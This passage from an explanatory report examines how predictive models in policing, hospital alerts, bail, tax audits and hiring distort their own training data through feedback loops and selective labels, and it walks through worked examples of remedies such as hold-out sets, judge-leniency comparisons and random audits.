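The simulated patrols had no effect on crime or reporting, so this is a selection effect without a feedback loop. Policing might create a loop by changing how many victims call the police. Akpinar and colleagues cite a study of Milwaukee that found residents, particularly in Black neighborhoods, were far less likely to report crimes after news of police violence against an unarmed Black man. A model fitted to those reports would predict less crime in those neighborhoods even if crime had not fallen. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting*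 (2026) proposes looking for such distortions by comparing an area's records with those of similar areas, but warns that unusual records are not an estimate of how much crime is missing from them.

### The alternative to an algorithm

Departments without forecasting software usually send patrols to places with many recorded crimes, so they can create the same loop. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of both approaches in Baltimore. Predictive policing was more accurate and on average less biased than traditional hot-spot policing, but its bias grew faster, so it might have become the more biased of the two in a longer simulation. In some versions, the excess patrols went to white neighborhoods, the opposite of the Oakland result.

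Officers can also misread crime records. *Police Officers Neglect Data Selection in Crime Predictions* (González, De Martini and colleagues, 2025, preliminary draft) describes an experiment in which 182 Colombian police captains judged which of two fictitious neighborhoods had more crime. For example, a neighborhood with 120 reports and a 75% reporting rate has 160 crimes, while one with 100 reports and a 50% rate has 200. The captains were right 77% of the time when the neighborhood with more reports also had more crime, but only 41% of the time when they needed to adjust for reporting rates.

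In one version, one city began with a higher reporting rate, and choosing a city raised its reporting rate in the next round. In this version, 37% of the captains fell into a self-reinforcing pattern of overestimating crime in the city that began with more reporting. An algorithm that corrected for reporting did not improve the average prediction, because the captains who most needed its advice tended to reject it. Ensign and colleagues' correction could fail in the same way wherever officers are free to ignore the map.

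### What is in use now

Predictive policing sold as a separate product has largely receded in the United States, according to *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*, a 2026 review by the R Street Institute, a think tank. Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, and Santa Cruz, where the company began, banned predictive policing that year. PredPol renamed itself Geolitica, and SoundThinking, another police technology company, later took over its clients. In 2025, SoundThinking announced that the number of agencies using ResourceRouter, its software for directing patrols, had more than doubled. Police in South Bend, Indiana, use it. Since February 2025, the European Union has banned systems that predict crime by profiling individuals.

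None of the studies described here followed a deployed system through repeated retraining and measured whether its errors grew. The Los Angeles trial came closest, since its forecasts changed daily for months, but it had no comparison areas outside the feedback loop. The Markup says there have been few independent reviews because the companies have not released their raw data.

Besides forecasts and patrol logs, such a study would need a measure of crime that does not come from the police and is available for areas small enough to compare with the forecasts. The main American survey of crime victims gives results only for the whole country and for urban, suburban and rural areas as groups. Even the districts in Bogotá's survey are larger than the few blocks to which a patrol map may direct officers.

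## Hospital risk alerts: treatment hides the outcome that was predicted

A hospital risk alert is useful only if it helps prevent the harm it predicts. The model behind the alert uses blood tests, vital signs and other entries in the electronic record to estimate a patient's chance of kidney injury, death or some other harm. If the estimate is high enough, staff get a warning and can act on it. If they prevent the harm, the record shows a patient who looked dangerously ill but came to no harm, and the next version of the model is trained on that record.

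### An alert that switches itself off

Suppose 1,000 patients of one kind arrive every year. Without extra treatment 40% would die, and with it 20% would. The alert goes off at an estimated risk of 30% or more. A model trained before the alert existed correctly estimates their untreated risk at 40%, so in the first year staff treat all 1,000 patients and 200 die. The hospital then refits the model to that year's records, and the estimate falls to 20%. In the second year the alert doesn't go off, nobody gets the extra treatment, and 400 die. The next refit brings back the 40% estimate and the alert.

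This is the same alternation as in the Wisconsin schools example. Each version of the model exactly fits the data from the year it was trained on but is off by 20 points the next year. Deaths average 300 a year, compared with 200 if the hospital had never retrained the model.

The refitted model stops issuing the alert only because the alert led to treatment that prevented deaths. If staff had acted on only a third of the warnings, 33% of patients would have died and the refitted model would still issue the alert. Lenert and colleagues warned in 2019 that the more effective a model and its treatments are, the faster the model will appear to degrade. In the first year of the example, the model predicted 400 deaths and only 200 occurred. A monitoring team would normally retrain a model after seeing such a gap.

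Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, analyzed what happens when staff give more treatment the higher the forecast risk. Let h(ρ) be the actual risk that results when staff respond to a forecast of ρ. Each refit replaces ρ with h(ρ). More treatment lowers risk, so h slopes downward and exactly one forecast equals the risk that results from it. If the slope there is −1 or steeper, successive forecasts eventually alternate between two values. If h is flatter than that everywhere, they converge to that forecast.

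For example, suppose each percentage point of forecast risk prompts enough treatment to lower actual risk by half a point. If the first forecast is 40%, retraining produces forecasts of 20%, 30%, 25% and 27.5%, which eventually settle at 26.7%. That final forecast is accurate, but patients are worse off than they were under the first one, when treatment lowered their risk from 40% to 20%. Liley and colleagues show that the forecast retraining settles on is not, in general, the one that makes the best use of limited treatment.

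Retraining can also hide the danger of a single feature. In another of their examples, a score shows that a drug raises the risk of emergency admission, so doctors take patients off it. The next version is trained on patients who were on the drug when the score was calculated and then did well, so it underestimates the drug's danger. Scotland's health service had to consider this kind of problem with SPARRA, a score that predicts emergency admissions. According to *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, family doctors could already see and act on version 3 scores when researchers were preparing version 4.

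### Simulated intensive care

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated the loop with the records of 130,000 patients in New York and Boston. They divided the Boston records into ten periods and trained a model to predict death in intensive care. In each later period, they changed some of the deaths the model had correctly predicted into survivals, as if the warning had worked, then retrained the model. They always set the cut-off so that the model would catch 90% of deaths.

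When warnings prevented only 5% of the deaths the model correctly predicted, one round of retraining cut its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged, from 44% to 27%. Average specificity over all the rounds was 60% when warnings had no effect, 48% when they prevented 5% of those deaths and 41% when they prevented half.

Something besides prevention probably contributed to the drop, since preventing ten times as many deaths lowered the average by only another seven points. The simulation also assumed that staff neglected 1% of the patients the model correctly rated as low-risk, and that these patients died. Such deaths are very hard to predict, so a model that has to catch 90% of all deaths must flag many more survivors.

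A hospital can spoil the data for a new model even if it never retrains the old one. In a second experiment, a model that predicts kidney injury was in use before anyone trained a model to predict death. The new model's training data had originally contained 1,074 deaths, 404 of them linked to a kidney injury. If half of the correct kidney warnings worked, 185 of those deaths disappeared from the data. The new model's specificity fell from 63% to 54%, while its ranking score, the same measure used for the credit scorecards, fell only from 0.86 to 0.83.

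Vaid and colleagues also simulated using the two models side by side. When staff acted on 10% of correct predictions, fewer than 1% of each model's forecasts became invalid. When they acted on 75%, about a quarter of the kidney forecasts and 30% of the death forecasts became invalid. The simulation assumed that acting on one forecast changed the patient enough to invalidate the other, so we can't use it to estimate how often this would matter in practice. The researchers recommend issuing new forecasts after every change in treatment.

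### Evidence from working hospitals

*A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) noted that nobody had yet observed such feedback loops in healthcare. Direct evidence is still scarce. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems in routine use at a large healthcare organization. In all four, forecasts drifted away from actual rates after launch, often before the models got worse at ranking patients. The drift was more closely associated with missing or late data than with changes in the patients. But Kopanitsa excluded systems that were retrained during the study and did not separate the effect of successful warnings, which would also make forecasts look too high.

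Retraining does help when the model is not the cause of the change. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* trained a model on 2016 and 2017 data to predict which emergency patients a hospital would admit, then tested it on the next six years. Its accuracy was 83.0% without retraining and 85.9% with retraining every six months. Retraining every three months was no better. The forecasts were simulated for past patients, so they could not change who was admitted.

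When a model's forecasts no longer match the hospital's records, the hospital needs to know why before it retrains the model. The patients may have changed, or staff may have acted on the warnings, and both can look the same in the outcome data.

### When the forecast ends treatment

A warning usually leads to more treatment, but a forecast of poor recovery can lead to less. Many people who survive a cardiac arrest remain in a coma, and their doctors and families have to decide whether to continue life support. If they withdraw it because of a pessimistic forecast, the patient dies and the forecast appears to have been right.

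Suppose a hospital has 200 such patients. With continued treatment, 10% of one half would recover and 60% of the other half would. A model forecasts exactly these rates, and the hospital withdraws life support whenever the forecast is below 15%. Ten people die who would have recovered. The model's ranking score rises from 0.77 to 0.86, because nobody with a low forecast now recovers. Refitting the model on these outcomes lowers the 10% forecast to zero, and no later patient of that kind stays on life support long enough to show that the forecast is wrong.

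*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can harm a group of patients and still rank patients well after deployment. It also shows that a model whose forecasts match actual rates both before and after deployment is useless for making decisions. If 10% of the patients with a 10% forecast recovered before the hospital used the model, and 10% still do, the model has not changed how many recover. A good match after deployment is therefore no evidence that a model helps, and a worse match may mean its warnings work.

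In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated the self-confirming loop with records of 31,269 intensive-care patients, about 10% of whom died. Whenever the model wrongly predicted death and staff trusted it, the simulation recorded a death, as if staff had given only palliative care. A model updated every year did better than one never updated when this feedback was absent, but worse when it was present. False alarms became steadily more common when staff always trusted the model. In one test, though, the score for how well the model ranked patients by risk hardly changed, because the model raised its estimates for everyone without much changing their order.

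Adam and colleagues call this a worst case, and it is extreme. Their models initially flagged 20% of the patients who would survive. If all those patients died, deaths per 1,000 patients would rise from 100 to 280, which a hospital would surely notice. The loop was weaker when staff sometimes relied on their own judgment. It was strongest when the model was trained only on the latest data, which would otherwise be a sensible way to keep it current.

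Doctors can create the same gap in the data without a model. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,497 people who were comatose after a cardiac arrest and treated at one American hospital. For 1,429 of them, nobody can know whether they would have recovered with continued treatment. Of these, 867 died after doctors withdrew life support, and the other 562 had organ failure or another cardiac arrest.

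Among the remaining 1,068 patients, 68% recovered. The overall recovery rate is 29% if we count all the unknown cases as failures and 86% if we count them all as recoveries. Researchers have often counted them as failures, and Shen and colleagues explain that a model trained that way largely learns when doctors used to give up.

### Diagnoses that exist only for tested patients

Some heart disease can be confirmed only by catheterization, in which doctors thread a thin tube into the heart's arteries to look for blockages. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* examines what models learn from the electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) of patients who had this test. Many heart attacks show up on an ECG, but unstable angina, a dangerous shortage of blood to the heart, may not. Doctors tend to catheterize a patient with a normal ECG only if something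 else worries them, such as symptoms, which are not in the model's data.

This can reverse what a model learns, as in this invented example. Of 1,000 patients with abnormal ECGs, 200 have a disease that shows on an ECG and 100 have a hidden disease that does not. Of 1,000 patients with normal ECGs, 100 have the hidden disease. Doctors test 90% of patients with the hidden disease because of their symptoms. They test 60% of the other patients with abnormal ECGs and 10% of the other patients with normal ECGs.

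| ECG | Diseased, all patients | Diseased, tested | Diseased, untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 210 of 630 (33%) | 90 of 370 (24%) |
| Normal | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 90 of 180 (50%) | 10 of 820 (1%) |

A model trained on the tested patients learns that a normal ECG is the more dangerous kind. Among the untested patients, for whom a hospital would want to use it, the opposite is true. In general, if a share π of patients have the hidden disease, the odds of finding it in a tested patient with ECG x are

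π/(1 − π) × a(x)/b(x)

where a(x) is the chance of a test for patients with the hidden disease and b(x) is the chance for those without it. For a normal ECG in the example, this is 1/9 × 0.9/0.1 = 1, or even odds.

The researchers found a similar reversal in real data. They trained three models on emergency patients who had been catheterized, to predict who would then get a stent or bypass surgery. On a ranking measure where 0.5 is no better than chance, the models scored 0.74 to 0.77 among catheterized patients. Among untested patients, they scored only 0.38 to 0.48 at predicting death and other serious cardiac events within 30 days.

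Scores differed greatly depending on which diagnosis a model was trained to recognize. Models trained on Chinese patients to recognize different kinds of heart attack scored 0.68 to 0.71 on the same untested patients, while one trained to recognize unstable angina scored 0.31. Among the tenth of patients that model rated lowest, 34% had a serious event, compared with 6% of the tenth it rated highest.

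These events are an imperfect measure of missed heart disease. Some untested patients may have been too frail for catheterization and died of something else, which could explain part of the reversal. But frailty alone would not easily explain why models trained on visible heart attacks did so much better on the same patients.

No model influenced who got tested in this study. If a hospital used such a model to choose patients for testing, the test results would correct some of its errors. In the example, testing everyone with a normal ECG would show that 10% of them had the disease, not 50%. Patients the model wrongly rated as safe would be like a lender's refused applicants, since they would get a diagnosis only if a doctor overruled the model.

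In a simulation, the researchers gave more weight to tested patients who resembled untested ones. This failed when the weights were based only on the ECG, but worked when they also included the other information doctors used to decide whom to test. A hospital could therefore record why doctors order each test, or train the model only on diseases that an ECG can reveal. The second option is risky for patients with unstable angina, because staff might be reassured by a low score even though the model was never trained to find that disease.

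### Recording the treatment

To keep treatment from hiding the risk, a hospital can record who got the extra treatment and estimate what the risk would have been without it. If staff treat every patient the alert flags, however, the new records contain no untreated patients of that kind, so the estimate has to come from records made before the alert.

If staff treat only some of the 1,000 patients, they usually have a reason. Suppose they treat 800 and leave 200 who look healthier untreated, and 25% of those 200 die. A model that compared treated and untreated patients would estimate the untreated risk at 25%, which is below the cut-off, and the alert would stop firing again. The hospital would also need to record what made those 200 look healthier.

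Vaid and colleagues tested two simple versions of this remedy. One added a feature showing whether staff had acted on a patient's prediction, and the other dropped patients from the training data if staff had acted. Neither fully restored specificity, and models with the extra feature relied on it too much. Adam and colleagues had more success by dropping every new patient their model had flagged. The model then depends on older records to learn about high-risk patients, and these records become more outdated every year.

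Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, a summary of Vaid and colleagues' 2023 paper, calls for hospitals to start tracking the patients affected by predictions. Vaid and colleagues say that a hospital would have to stop using its models until it had a suitable tracking system. Patients would go without useful warnings in the meantime.

Another approach, suggested by Liley and colleagues, is to add the new model to the old one instead of replacing it. In the example, the old model would still predict a 40% risk and staff would still treat the patient, so the new model's 20% would correctly describe the risk that remains after treatment. But each further version can lead to more treatment, and the hospital may not be able to afford the total cost.

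### Holding back some alerts

Liley and colleagues also propose a hold-out set, a group of patients for whom the hospital calculates no risk score. The hospital trains the next version of the model only on these patients. If it chooses them at random, comparing their outcomes with those of scored patients also shows whether the alert saves lives.

Suppose the hospital holds out 100 of the 1,000 patients each year. About 40 of them die instead of 20, so total deaths rise from 200 to 220, still far fewer than the average of 300 under ordinary retraining. Holding out only 25 would cause fewer deaths among the held-out patients, but there is a 15% chance that fewer than 30% of them die, in which case the alert stops for a year and about 200 more people die. Including this risk, deaths average about 231 a year with 25 patients held out and 223 with 100. The hospital could reduce the risk by combining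 the held-out groups from several years, if the patients had not changed much.

The extra deaths occur among the held-out patients, who get no benefit in return. These patients still receive ordinary care, and a doctor who is worried about one of them can give the extra treatment anyway. A hold-out is easiest to defend while nobody knows whether the alert works, and much harder to justify once the hospital knows that the alert halves deaths. But retraining is also most likely to stop the alerts that are this effective.

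Adam and colleagues think clinics would not accept randomized predictions, because doctors would lose trust in a model that treated two similar patients differently. A hospital could withhold alerts only for patients near the cut-off, who have less to lose, but it would learn little about patients with a predicted risk of 40%. For decisions about life support, a hospital could hide the forecast from doctors, but they might still withdraw treatment on their own judgment. Requiring them to continue treatment would override some families' wishes and could leave some patients alive with severe brain damage.

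### Asking experts about outcomes nobody saw

Shen and colleagues used expert opinion instead. At least three experts had read a summary of each of the 1,429 cases with unknown outcomes and estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving the hospital alive if treatment had continued. Most of their estimates were 1% or less. A model trained only on patients with known outcomes predicted much higher chances, and differed from the experts' average by 41 percentage points in a typical case.

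The researchers then trained models to agree with the experts as well as with the known outcomes. The version that agreed most closely was 5 points away from the experts on average, but its squared error on patients with known outcomes rose from 0.12 to 0.41. Predicting a 68% chance of recovery for all of those patients would have given an error of 0.22. Part of the increase came from a setting that counted each known poor outcome 32 times. The models also had only nine basic facts about each patient, probably too few to tell apart similar patients when one had recovered and doctors had judged the other hopeless. The ranking score stayed at 0.88, so a hospital that checked only the ranking would have seen no difference between the two models.

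Nobody can check the experts' estimates for these patients. A hospital could test the same experts on summaries of patients who stayed on life support, but those patients were probably healthier to begin with. If the experts are too pessimistic in the same way as the doctors who withdrew treatment, a model trained to agree with them will repeat the mistake, and families may end treatment because of it. Small errors matter because the researchers treat a 1% chance of recovery as a clinically important threshold. The model that agreed most closely with the experts also predicted very low chances of recovery for patients whom every expert had placed above that threshold.

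## Bail, tax audits and hiring: using chance to recover missing cases

An expert's estimate of a missing outcome is hard to check, but chance sometimes reveals the outcome. When a court's rota sends two similar defendants to different judges, one may go home while the other waits in jail, and the released defendant's behaviour gives some idea of what the jailed one would have done. Tax authorities audit some returns at random, and employers occasionally interview people they would usually turn down. Both produce labels that the usual decisions would not, just as a lender with a fixed cut-off gets them by randomly approving some applicants who miss it.

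### Lenient and strict judges

Soon after an arrest, an American bail judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial, sometimes only after paying a deposit. In New York City, judges rotate among courtrooms and shifts, so defendants arrested at the same time and place get a lenient or a strict judge largely by luck.

In their 2017 paper on selective labels, Lakkaraju and colleagues used this luck to test predictive models with a method they called contraction. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each get 1,000 defendants by rota. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 270 miss court. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 225 miss court. To test a model, we rank the lenient judge's 900 releases by the model's estimate of risk and pretend to detain the riskiest 100 as well. If 60 of those 100 missed court, 210 of the remaining 800 did. Combining the lenient judge's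 decisions with the model's ranking would then detain 200 people, as the strict judge did, but 15 fewer defendants would miss court.

The method can test a rule that detains more people than the lenient judge, because detaining someone the judge released only removes a known outcome. It can't test a rule that detains fewer, because the outcomes of the additional people released would be unknown.

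Jon Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues applied the idea to New York in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). Starting from the releases of the most lenient judges, they found that a model could match the stricter judges' results while detaining fewer additional people. They also simulated replacing the judges' ranking of defendants with the model's. That could have cut crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no more crime. ("Crime" here mostly means missing court, the only risk New York law tells judges to consider.)

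The simulation is weaker evidence than the contraction test because it had to estimate outcomes for detained defendants from those of released defendants with similar records. But the observed data alone show that judges released almost half of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and that 56% of those released missed court.

### When judges see facts the data lack

The contraction example tests the judge and the model together, since the lenient judge detains 100 people and the model picks 100 more. A court that replaced the judge with the model might get a different result. Suppose the model alone would also detain 200 people, but would release 50 of those the judge detained. It would have to pick another 50 from the people she released, and suppose 25 of them missed court. Of the 750 she released who would still go free, 185 missed court. Nobody knows how many of the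 50 she detained would have missed court, so the total could be anything from 185 to 235. The model could therefore do better or worse than the strict judge, whose total was 225.

If those 50 resembled released defendants with the same recorded facts, the model would probably do better. But one of them may have told the judge he was leaving the state, and the data wouldn't include that. The model would do worse if more than 40 of the 50 missed court. Starting with a more lenient judge reduces this problem, because fewer outcomes are missing.

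*Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) represents such facts with an invented variable, u, which affects both the judge's decision and the chance that the defendant misses court. An analyst can vary the strength of u to see how strong it would have to be to overturn a result. Because the analyst can't learn u's true strength from the data, this method can test a conclusion but can't correct the data.

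The randomly assigned judge must also affect outcomes only through the decision to release. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) treats the assigned judge as an instrumental variable, the economists' term for something that influences a decision and meets this condition. If lenient judges also gave sterner warnings about coming back to court, the people they released would be poor evidence of how other defendants would behave.

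In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the bail hearings at which the judge received a risk score. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) notes that selective labels remained a problem, because nobody could see what people given cash bail would have done without it. Withholding the score at random, like withholding hospital alerts, helps show what the score changes, but it doesn't force the release of anyone the judge would have detained either way.

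### Estimating outcomes for everyone

A judge who released everyone would solve the problem, because the people released would be a fair sample of all defendants. No New York judge did, but some came fairly close. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) used 595,186 cases before 268 judges to estimate the outcomes if a judge had released everyone.

For each judge, Arnold and colleagues calculated the share of defendants released and the share of those released who missed court or were arrested again, which they call misconduct. Judges who released a larger share of defendants generally had higher misconduct rates. Arnold and colleagues drew a curve through these points, separately for white and Black defendants, and extended it to a release rate of 100%. Using their preferred curve, they estimate that the misconduct rate would be 34.6% if every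 white defendant were released and 43.6% if every Black defendant were. A straight line gives 33.8% and 40.0%.

These two averages are enough to compare release rates for people who would have behaved the same way. The table shows the calculation using the city's overall rates.

| Per 100 defendants | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Would avoid misconduct | 65.4 | 56.4 |
| Released and avoided it | 56.3 (86%) | 46.4 (82%) |
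| Would commit misconduct | 34.6 | 43.6 |
| Released and committed it | 20.4 (59%) | 23.1 (53%) |

Judges released 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants. Part of this 7.2-point gap reflects the difference in estimated risk. But Black defendants were also, on average, about 4.7 points less likely to be released than white defendants who would have behaved the same way. After adjusting for differences between courts and shifts, the gap is 6.8 points, of which Arnold and colleagues attribute 4.2 to the release decisions themselves. Using the straight line instead, the estimate is 5.4 points.

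This method can work even when judges see unrecorded facts, because it compares whole caseloads that chance made similar. It is weakest where the curve extends beyond the most lenient judges, because the people even they detain might be far more dangerous than the trend suggests, or less so. Arnold and colleagues tested the method on a risk estimate calculated from each defendant's record, which they knew for both released and detained people. The extended curves came close to the true averages. This supports using the method for risk based on recorded facts, but can't show whether it is accurate when risk also depends on unrecorded ones.

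They also calculated the possible range of misconduct rates without using a curve. The rate for all white defendants is 20.4% if none of those detained would have committed misconduct, and 43.7% if all of them would have. For Black defendants, the range is 23.1% to 53.6%. These ranges are too wide to settle much on their own, but data from lenient judges narrow them. Using a release rate of 80%, the part of the racial gap due to judges' decisions is between 2 and 9 points, and using 90%, it is between 4 and 7. The curve therefore affects the exact size of the disparity but not the finding that one exists.

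A predictive model still needs much more than an average for each race. The same calculation becomes noisy for smaller groups, such as people charged with violent offenses. Rearrest also depends partly on where police patrol, so it may be an unfair label even if random assignment of judges makes the sample representative.

### Comparing two rules without knowing the missing outcomes

Bounds on a rule's accuracy are often too wide to show whether another rule would be better. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) show in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that two rules can sometimes be compared anyway, even if judges used information missing from the data. If both rules make the same decision about a defendant, they are both right or both wrong, so a missing outcome affects the comparison only where the rules disagree.

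Suppose there are two kinds of defendant, with 1,000 of each. The old rule detains everyone, and the new rule detains only the first kind. Judges actually released 500 of the first kind, of whom 200 came to court, and 900 of the second kind, of whom 600 came. A rule makes an error when it detains someone who would have come to court or releases someone who would not.

The old rule makes between 800 and 1,400 errors, depending on the missing outcomes, and the new rule makes between 500 and 1,100. Although these ranges overlap, the new rule makes at least 200 fewer errors whatever the missing people would have done. The 500 missing outcomes for the first kind affect both rules equally, so only the 100 missing outcomes for the second kind can change the gap between them. In the worst case for the new rule, all 100 would have missed court, and it makes 400 errors on the second kind while the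 old rule makes 600.

Liu and colleagues prove that we need to check only this worst case, in which the old rule is right about every missing person. If an alternative makes fewer errors than the old rule for each of two groups in that case, and the gap between the groups' detention rates is no larger, it is an improvement whatever the missing outcomes are. Their method also finds the alternative with the largest guaranteed improvement.

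The result assumes that a needless detention and a missed court date are equally bad, which few courts would accept, and it measures fairness only by comparing how often each group gets a decision. It also still requires common support, because every kind of defendant must have some recorded outcomes of both sorts. Where judges release few people, the guarantee usually no longer holds. If judges had released only 100 of the second kind, even a perfect record among those 100 could not outweigh the 900 unknown outcomes. The paper is theoretical and has yet to be applied to real data.

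### Random tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses chance more deliberately. It audits most returns because something about them looks wrong, but its National Research Program audits a random sample, in which some types of return are more likely to be included. Examiners check these returns almost line by line. From 2010 to 2014, the program covered between 13,500 and 15,500 returns a year, or roughly one in 10,000. It accounted for about 2% of audits of 2014 returns.

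Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, used both kinds of audit, for different purposes. They measured the racial disparity with about 780,000 ordinary audits among 148 million returns. The IRS doesn't record race, so they estimated each taxpayer's chance of being Black from name and neighborhood. They then calculated lower and upper limits for the disparity, using two formulas whose errors should run in opposite directions. The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. By the lower estimate, the rates were 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others.

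Most of the disparity was among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, which tops up the earnings of low- and middle-income workers. Ordinary audits couldn't explain it, because they reveal underpaid tax only on the returns the IRS chose to examine, so Elzayn and colleagues used 71,878 random audits from five years. Black claimants tended to underpay by more, but they were still audited more often than other claimants who underpaid by similar amounts.

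They then treated the randomly audited claimants as a small test population in which the correct result of every return was known. They tried different ways of choosing 1.45% of the returns, the actual audit rate for claimants. The table uses the lower of their two estimates of disparity.

| Basis for choosing audits | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS practice | 3.00% | 1.04% |
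| Predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| True overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted total underpayment | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| True total underpayment | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The racial disparity in audits reverses if the model predicts total underpayment instead of overclaimed credits. Overclaimed credits often come from claiming a child who doesn't meet the rules, a mistake that is more common on Black taxpayers' returns. The largest total underpayments come mostly from people who hide business income, who are disproportionately not Black. Audits chosen by predicted total underpayment would find an average of $10,164 each, compared with $5,952 for audits chosen by predicted overclaimed credits. They would also cost much more, because auditing a claimant's return costs about $370 if it has substantial business income and about $23 otherwise. The extra tax found would still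 far exceed the extra cost.

The ordinary audits could not have supported this comparison, because an agency that looks mainly for doubtful claims about children collects plenty of labels for those claims and few for hidden business income. If it retrained only on those audits, it would keep getting better evidence about the mistakes it was already looking for. About 14,000 random audits a year were enough to show the mistakes it was missing.

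It is unclear how many of these audits the IRS is still carrying out in 2026. GAO, the agency that audits the US government for Congress, reports that the IRS has redesigned the program and now uses AI models to select its audits, without controls that fully meet accountability standards. Weighting can still make such a sample represent everyone, but only if every return has some chance of being selected. Falling staff numbers also threaten these line-by-line audits, which take a lot of staff time and are not aimed at the returns likely to bring in the most money. According to Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections*, the number of examination and collection employees fell from 27,217 in late 2024 to 17,517 in January 2026.

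### A bonus for uncertainty

An employer could interview some applicants at random, but it can learn more from each interview by choosing people it knows little about. Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman tested this approach in *Hiring as Exploration* (2020), using applications for professional jobs at a large American company. They compared an ordinary model, trained on the results of past interviews, with one that adds a bonus for uncertainty. A standard form of the score is

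score = p̂(x) + α √(xᵀ V⁻¹ x)

Here x lists an applicant's features, p̂(x) is the estimated chance that an interview leads to a hire, and α sets how much the firm values learning. V adds up the features of everyone the firm has already interviewed, so the square root is larger the less an applicant resembles those people. The method is called an upper confidence bound because the score is roughly the highest success rate that is plausible given the evidence.

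If applicants fall into separate groups, the square root is 1/√n, where n is the number of past interviews in the group. Suppose a firm has interviewed 400 economics graduates and hired 80 (20%), but only 25 philosophy graduates and hired four (16%). An ordinary model ranks the economists higher. With α = 0.5, the bonus is 2.5 percentage points for economists and 10 for philosophers. Their scores are then 22.5% and 26%, so the firm interviews philosophers.

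If philosophers keep succeeding 16% of the time, their bonus shrinks until the economists overtake them after 35 more interviews. By then, the firm will have made between one and two fewer hires than it would have without the test. If philosophers' true success rate is 30%, their estimate rises as their bonus falls, and the firm keeps interviewing them because of the estimate. The bonus involves no lottery, but it does prevent a few unlucky early results from permanently excluding a group.

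Both of Li, Raymond and Bergman's models chose applicants who were more likely to be hired than those the company's recruiters chose. Black and Hispanic applicants made up about a tenth of the people the company interviewed. The ordinary model would have selected far fewer of them, while the exploring model would have raised their share to nearly a quarter. In simulations where the quality of applicants changed over time, the exploring model also learned about the change faster.

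Many of the applicants the models chose had never been interviewed, so the researchers faced the selective-labels problem themselves. One way they addressed it was to compare lenient and strict recruiters, as others had compared judges. The label also has a weakness that exploration can't fix, because it records whether the company decided to hire the applicant after an interview. If interviewers underrate philosophers, interviewing more philosophers will produce more evidence of the interviewers' opinion.

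### Noise that lets a model correct its teachers

Human inconsistency can also recover some of the missing cases without anybody planning it, as Bo Cowgill, an economist at Columbia University, argued in a 2018 working paper. Recruiters can be biased against a group on average but also noisy, sometimes letting a member of the group through because they are tired, rushed or in a good mood. Like a small experiment, these exceptions provide outcomes for candidates who would otherwise have been rejected.

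Suppose recruiters interview 500 of 1,000 applicants from famous universities and only 50 of 1,000 from other colleges. Of those interviewed, 100 from famous universities (20%) and 15 from other colleges (30%) get job offers. A model trained to imitate the recruiters' choice of whom to interview would learn to avoid applicants from other colleges, while one trained on interview results would learn to prefer them. If the recruiters had been perfectly consistent and interviewed nobody from other colleges, neither model could have learned to correct their mistake.

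The correction fails if the exceptions weren't random. Perhaps the 50 had impressed a recruiter at a careers fair, and the files don't mention it. Then their 30% success rate is a poor guide to how the 950 whom the recruiters turned away would have done. This is the same problem as with the judge who hears that a defendant plans to leave the state, and past data alone can't rule it out.

Cowgill ran a field experiment at a company hiring for white-collar jobs. The experiment randomly assigned applicants whom a model rated highly enough to either an automatic interview or the usual human screening. The model's candidates were 14% more likely to pass the interviews and get an offer, and 18% more likely to accept one. Those hired were also 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive. The gains came mostly from unconventional candidates whom recruiters had judged inconsistently in the past,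 such as people from less selective colleges or without a referral.

This is good evidence that a model can improve on biased training data, at least at one company. It doesn't show how many good applicants the model missed, because the applicants it rated poorly were left to the recruiters. In a related result on bail, Kleinberg and colleagues found that a model that only imitated judges' typical decisions did better than the judges, which suggests that much of the judges' inconsistency was noise rather than private insight.

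If recruiters or judges all follow the same model, their decisions become more consistent, but the accidental exceptions disappear, along with the evidence that could be used to correct the model. The employer or court would then have to make exceptions on purpose to get that evidence.

### Who bears the cost

A random audit burdens the person chosen for the benefit of everyone else. The National Taxpayer Advocate's *2025 Purple Book* (2024), a set of recommendations to Congress from the IRS's internal watchdog, describes a 1995 hearing about an earlier version of the program. Some at the hearing felt strongly that the audited taxpayers were bearing the burden of research for the whole tax system. Proposals included paying them or waiving any tax, interest and penalties resulting from the audit. Payment seems better, since a waiver gives the most to those who underpaid the most. At $1,000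 each, compensating 14,000 people would cost $14 million a year, or about ten cents for every return filed.

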